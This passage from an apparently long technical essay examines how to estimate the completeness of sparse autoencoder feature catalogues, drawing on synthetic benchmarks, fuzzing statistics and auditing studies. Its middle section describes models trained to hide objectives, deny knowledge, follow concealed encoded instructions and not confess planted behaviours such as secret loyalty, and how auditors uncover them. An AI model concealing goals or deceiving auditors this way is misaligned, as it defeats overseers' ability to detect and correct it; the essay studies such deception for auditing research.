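Drawing at random from all the model's features would avoid this problem, but it would require the complete list that the test is supposed to check. Even with that list, if 20 features in a million were dangerous, a sample of 300 would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of including any of them.

### Synthetic data with known features

Researchers can know every feature if they make the data themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the right numbers of total and active latents, which nobody knows for a real model.

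When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. One of those three, BatchTopK, which chooses the strongest latents across a batch of examples instead of for each example, found 3 of the 3,200 features. A feature counted as found if some latent had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. The same three designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

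In a more realistic version, some features were active in about 6 per cent of examples and others in only one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so variance explained could not distinguish a catalogue with 43 per cent of the features from one with 8 per cent.

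Other synthetic tests show how much the result depends on the data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports an algorithm that recovers nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions. Each of the 100,000 examples combined three features, chosen with equal probability. Each feature therefore appeared about 73 times on average, and none was rare. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that autoencoders generally fail to recover every feature unless the features are extremely sparse, meaning very few are active at once. These results are compatible, because the first test used very sparse data, with only three of 4,096 features active in each example.

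*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features form hierarchies, as "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal" do, and some tend to occur together. The recommended dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for real language models are also thought to have fewer latents than the models have features.

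The best design, a Matryoshka autoencoder, averaged an F1 score of about 0.88 for how well each latent detected the feature closest to it. Simple classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97. The information was therefore in the activations, but the autoencoders did not separate it as well as the classifiers did. Another design, which picks its latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but matched the true features poorly.

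An F1 score of 0.88 is an average over the latents, so it measures the quality of the dictionary's entries rather than the share of features found. A dictionary of 4,096 perfect latents would score 1 even if it lacked three-quarters of the features. The benchmark's other main score, the average similarity when each latent is paired with a different feature, also leaves out the unpaired features. To support a completeness claim, researchers should also report the share of all the true features that have a match.

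Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Every feature in it is a direction, so a design that fails there has little chance of working on a real model, where some features may take other forms. Passing would be weaker evidence that a design works on real models, because they don't know how many features a real model has, how strongly those features are related, or what "unknown unknowns" the synthetic data leave out. Even the rarest features in the benchmark are active about once in 2,000 examples, far more often than many dangerous concepts would be.

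*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that researchers can measure recovery directly only when they know the true features. For real models they have to rely on indirect scores, which synthetic data can test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains autoencoders on the same synthetic model and checks whether three common scores rise with the true quality of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues used real language models to make dictionaries whose directions or activation patterns had to stay at or near random values. These scored about as well as ordinary dictionaries on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on editing the model's output (0.73 versus 0.72).

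This result shows that a high score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions. It does not show that ordinary dictionaries are random. In one of the restricted designs, each direction only had to keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point, so it could still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1).

### Planting a secret in a real model

Researchers can also train a real model to have a secret and see whether an auditor finds it. Software testers similarly plant faults in a program and count how many their tests miss. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that the number of undetected faults is only an ordinal measure of the defects that remain, so it can show that one program has more remaining defects than another, but not how many either has. The paper also relies on evidence that planted faults resemble real ones, and a test of a catalogue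 would need the same kind of evidence about planted features.

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to have an objective and conceal it, as the target of an auditing game. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of game with three types of secret. Some models gave hints about a word but refused to state it, some followed encoded instructions but refused to reveal them, and some had information about the user's gender but denied it. A second language model had to guess the secret.

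To give this auditor evidence from a dictionary, the researchers ranked the active latents by the score

average activation × ln(1 / frequency),

where the frequency is how often the latent is active in general. This favours latents that are strongly active on the prompt but rarely active elsewhere. The latents consistently helped the auditor, but less than prefilling, which needs no access to the model's internals. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue.

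The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for. For the model whose secret was the user's gender, the auditor only had to choose between two answers. The experiment therefore tested targeted search, and it provides little evidence about whether someone reading a catalogue would notice an unexpected danger.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor a harder task. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They then trained the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question each model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the behaviour.

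The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary questioning alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another language model write varied passages for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit for any kind of model tested.

This is discouraging for dictionaries as an auditing tool, but it doesn't show that the catalogues lacked the relevant features. The auditor saw only latents active on 50 general prompts, and some of the behaviours appear only in particular situations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that auditors sometimes failed to use a tool, to separate its useful output from noise, or to turn good evidence into the right guess. To test the catalogue itself, researchers would have to check whether any latent tracks the planted behaviour when the model displays it.

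Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples. Cywiński and colleagues worried that training on a few narrow examples would leave unusual traces in the activations, so they added ten times as many unrelated examples for two of their three types of model.

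A test can also use secrets that nobody planted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examines models that censor politically sensitive Chinese topics. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on general text, without adding any text about those topics. When they labelled the latents, they removed examples containing related keywords so that an auditor would not learn the censored facts from the examples instead of from the model.

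The number of planted behaviours also limits what such a test can show. If an auditor found all 14 behaviours in AuditBench, and those 14 were a random sample of the ones that matter, the miss rate could still be as high as 19 per cent.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Companies often make a new model by training an existing one further. If they have already checked the earlier version, they may only need to check the features that changed. Suppose a model has a million features and further training adds or alters 5,000. Reading those at one minute each would take a person about two weeks, instead of eight years for the full million.

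The two versions need a shared dictionary because separate dictionaries can differ even if the model has not changed, as the Pythia experiment showed. A crosscoder can provide a shared dictionary if it reads both versions at once.

A comparison can support the claim that the new version is safe only if the earlier version was safe. If the earlier catalogue missed a dangerous feature and further training doesn't change that feature, it won't be among the 5,000. The comparison can then support at most the claim that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, and only if every relevant change has been found.

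It also assumes that unchanged features keep the same uses, an assumption that can fail. In the experiment by Cywiński and colleagues, the original model could already decode base64 to some extent, and further training taught it to follow the decoded instructions without revealing them. A list of new features could leave out the decoding because the original model already had it. The list would also miss the optional-password fault, which comes from a weight rather than a new feature. Researchers would therefore also have to compare the connections between features.

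### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers also search for things without knowing how many there are. A fuzzer is a tool that runs a program on a huge number of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this as a search for species. Each input is an individual, and its species is defined by the path it takes through the program and whether the program crashes.

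An unseen kind of crash is then always an unseen species, so the chance that the next input causes one can't exceed the chance that it belongs to any new species, which the Good–Turing rate estimates. A tester who has found no crashes can report this upper limit, called the residual risk, without claiming that the program has no bugs.

Böhme illustrated the idea with a week-long test of libjpeg-turbo, a program that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had appeared once and 70 twice. The residual risk was 447 / 63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 8 in 10 million. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had run 973 million inputs and found 5,392 paths but no crashes.

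The estimated total was less steady than the rate. The Chao formula gives about 6,370 paths from the counts at 12 hours and about 5,200 from those at 24 hours, which is fewer than the fuzzer eventually found. Böhme's estimate at the end of the week was 5,408. The rate is also more useful for deciding whether to stop, because it shows how much more testing the next find is likely to take.

These figures cover only the inputs that this fuzzer can produce, as Böhme noted, and they depend on how it searches. Many fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that revealed something new, so the chance of finding a particular bug can rise during the test. Böhme's first study found that the estimators still performed reasonably well, but *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later concluded that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk for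 such fuzzers. A tester who relied on them might have to run the test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

The same could happen if researchers chose new documents based on the features they had just found. They can avoid this by setting aside a random sample of documents for the estimate and searching the rest however they like.

Discoveries that arrive together cause the opposite error. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the hundredth input enters a rarely used part of a program and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code at once. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good–Turing rate rises to 10.21 new pieces per input. That is a valid expected number but useless as a limit on a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one piece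 of code that no other input reaches. In the example, 3 of the 100 inputs do, so the estimated chance that the next input reaches anything new is 3 per cent. On real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's.

A document on an unfamiliar subject could similarly activate dozens of new features. In the earlier example, the rate was 0.006 new features per document. If the 60,000 features seen once were concentrated in 15,000 of the 10 million documents, the chance of the next document containing a new feature would be only 0.0015.

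*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) objects to the comparison with species because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same bug, and because repeated searches are not independent. The attempts to estimate a total from two dictionaries showed that both objections also apply to features. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing the estimators on artificial programs where the right answer is known, and checking whether the estimate changes with the unit of sampling. Researchers could do the same for features by using synthetic data and by comparing the estimates they get from counting tokens and from counting documents.

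### A sample statement for a catalogue

A statement of this kind for a feature catalogue might read as follows. The model and the numbers are invented.

> We examined version 3 of Model A at the residual stream after layer 20 of 40. We trained one TopK autoencoder with 1,000,000 latents, 64 of them active per token, which leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained. We ran 10 million documents, drawn at random from January's user conversations, and catalogued the 900,000 latents that became active. Of these documents, 15,000 activated at least one latent that no other document activated. We estimate that 0.15 per cent of further conversations drawn in the same way would activate a latent outside the catalogue. We also drew 300 concepts at random from a published list and found a latent for each. With 95 per cent confidence, the dictionary lacks less than 1 per cent of the concepts on that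 list. We make no claim about other layers, attention patterns, the unexplained variance or conversations unlike those in the sample.

If the service handles a million conversations a day, about 1,500 of them, or 0.15 per cent, would activate a latent that nobody has checked. Most of those latents would probably be harmless, but 0.15 per cent is the estimated upper limit on the share of conversations that activate an unchecked dangerous one.

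The rate covers only the autoencoder's million latents, so the statement also reports the unexplained variance and the recall test. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives several of the same details for Claude 3 Sonnet, including the layer, the dictionary sizes and an average of fewer than 300 active latents per token.

The limit also applies only if future conversations resemble January's. Users trying to trigger a dangerous behaviour do not choose prompts at random, so researchers would have to estimate a separate rate from conversations in which people were trying to make the model misbehave. That rate would cover only the kinds of attack those people tried.
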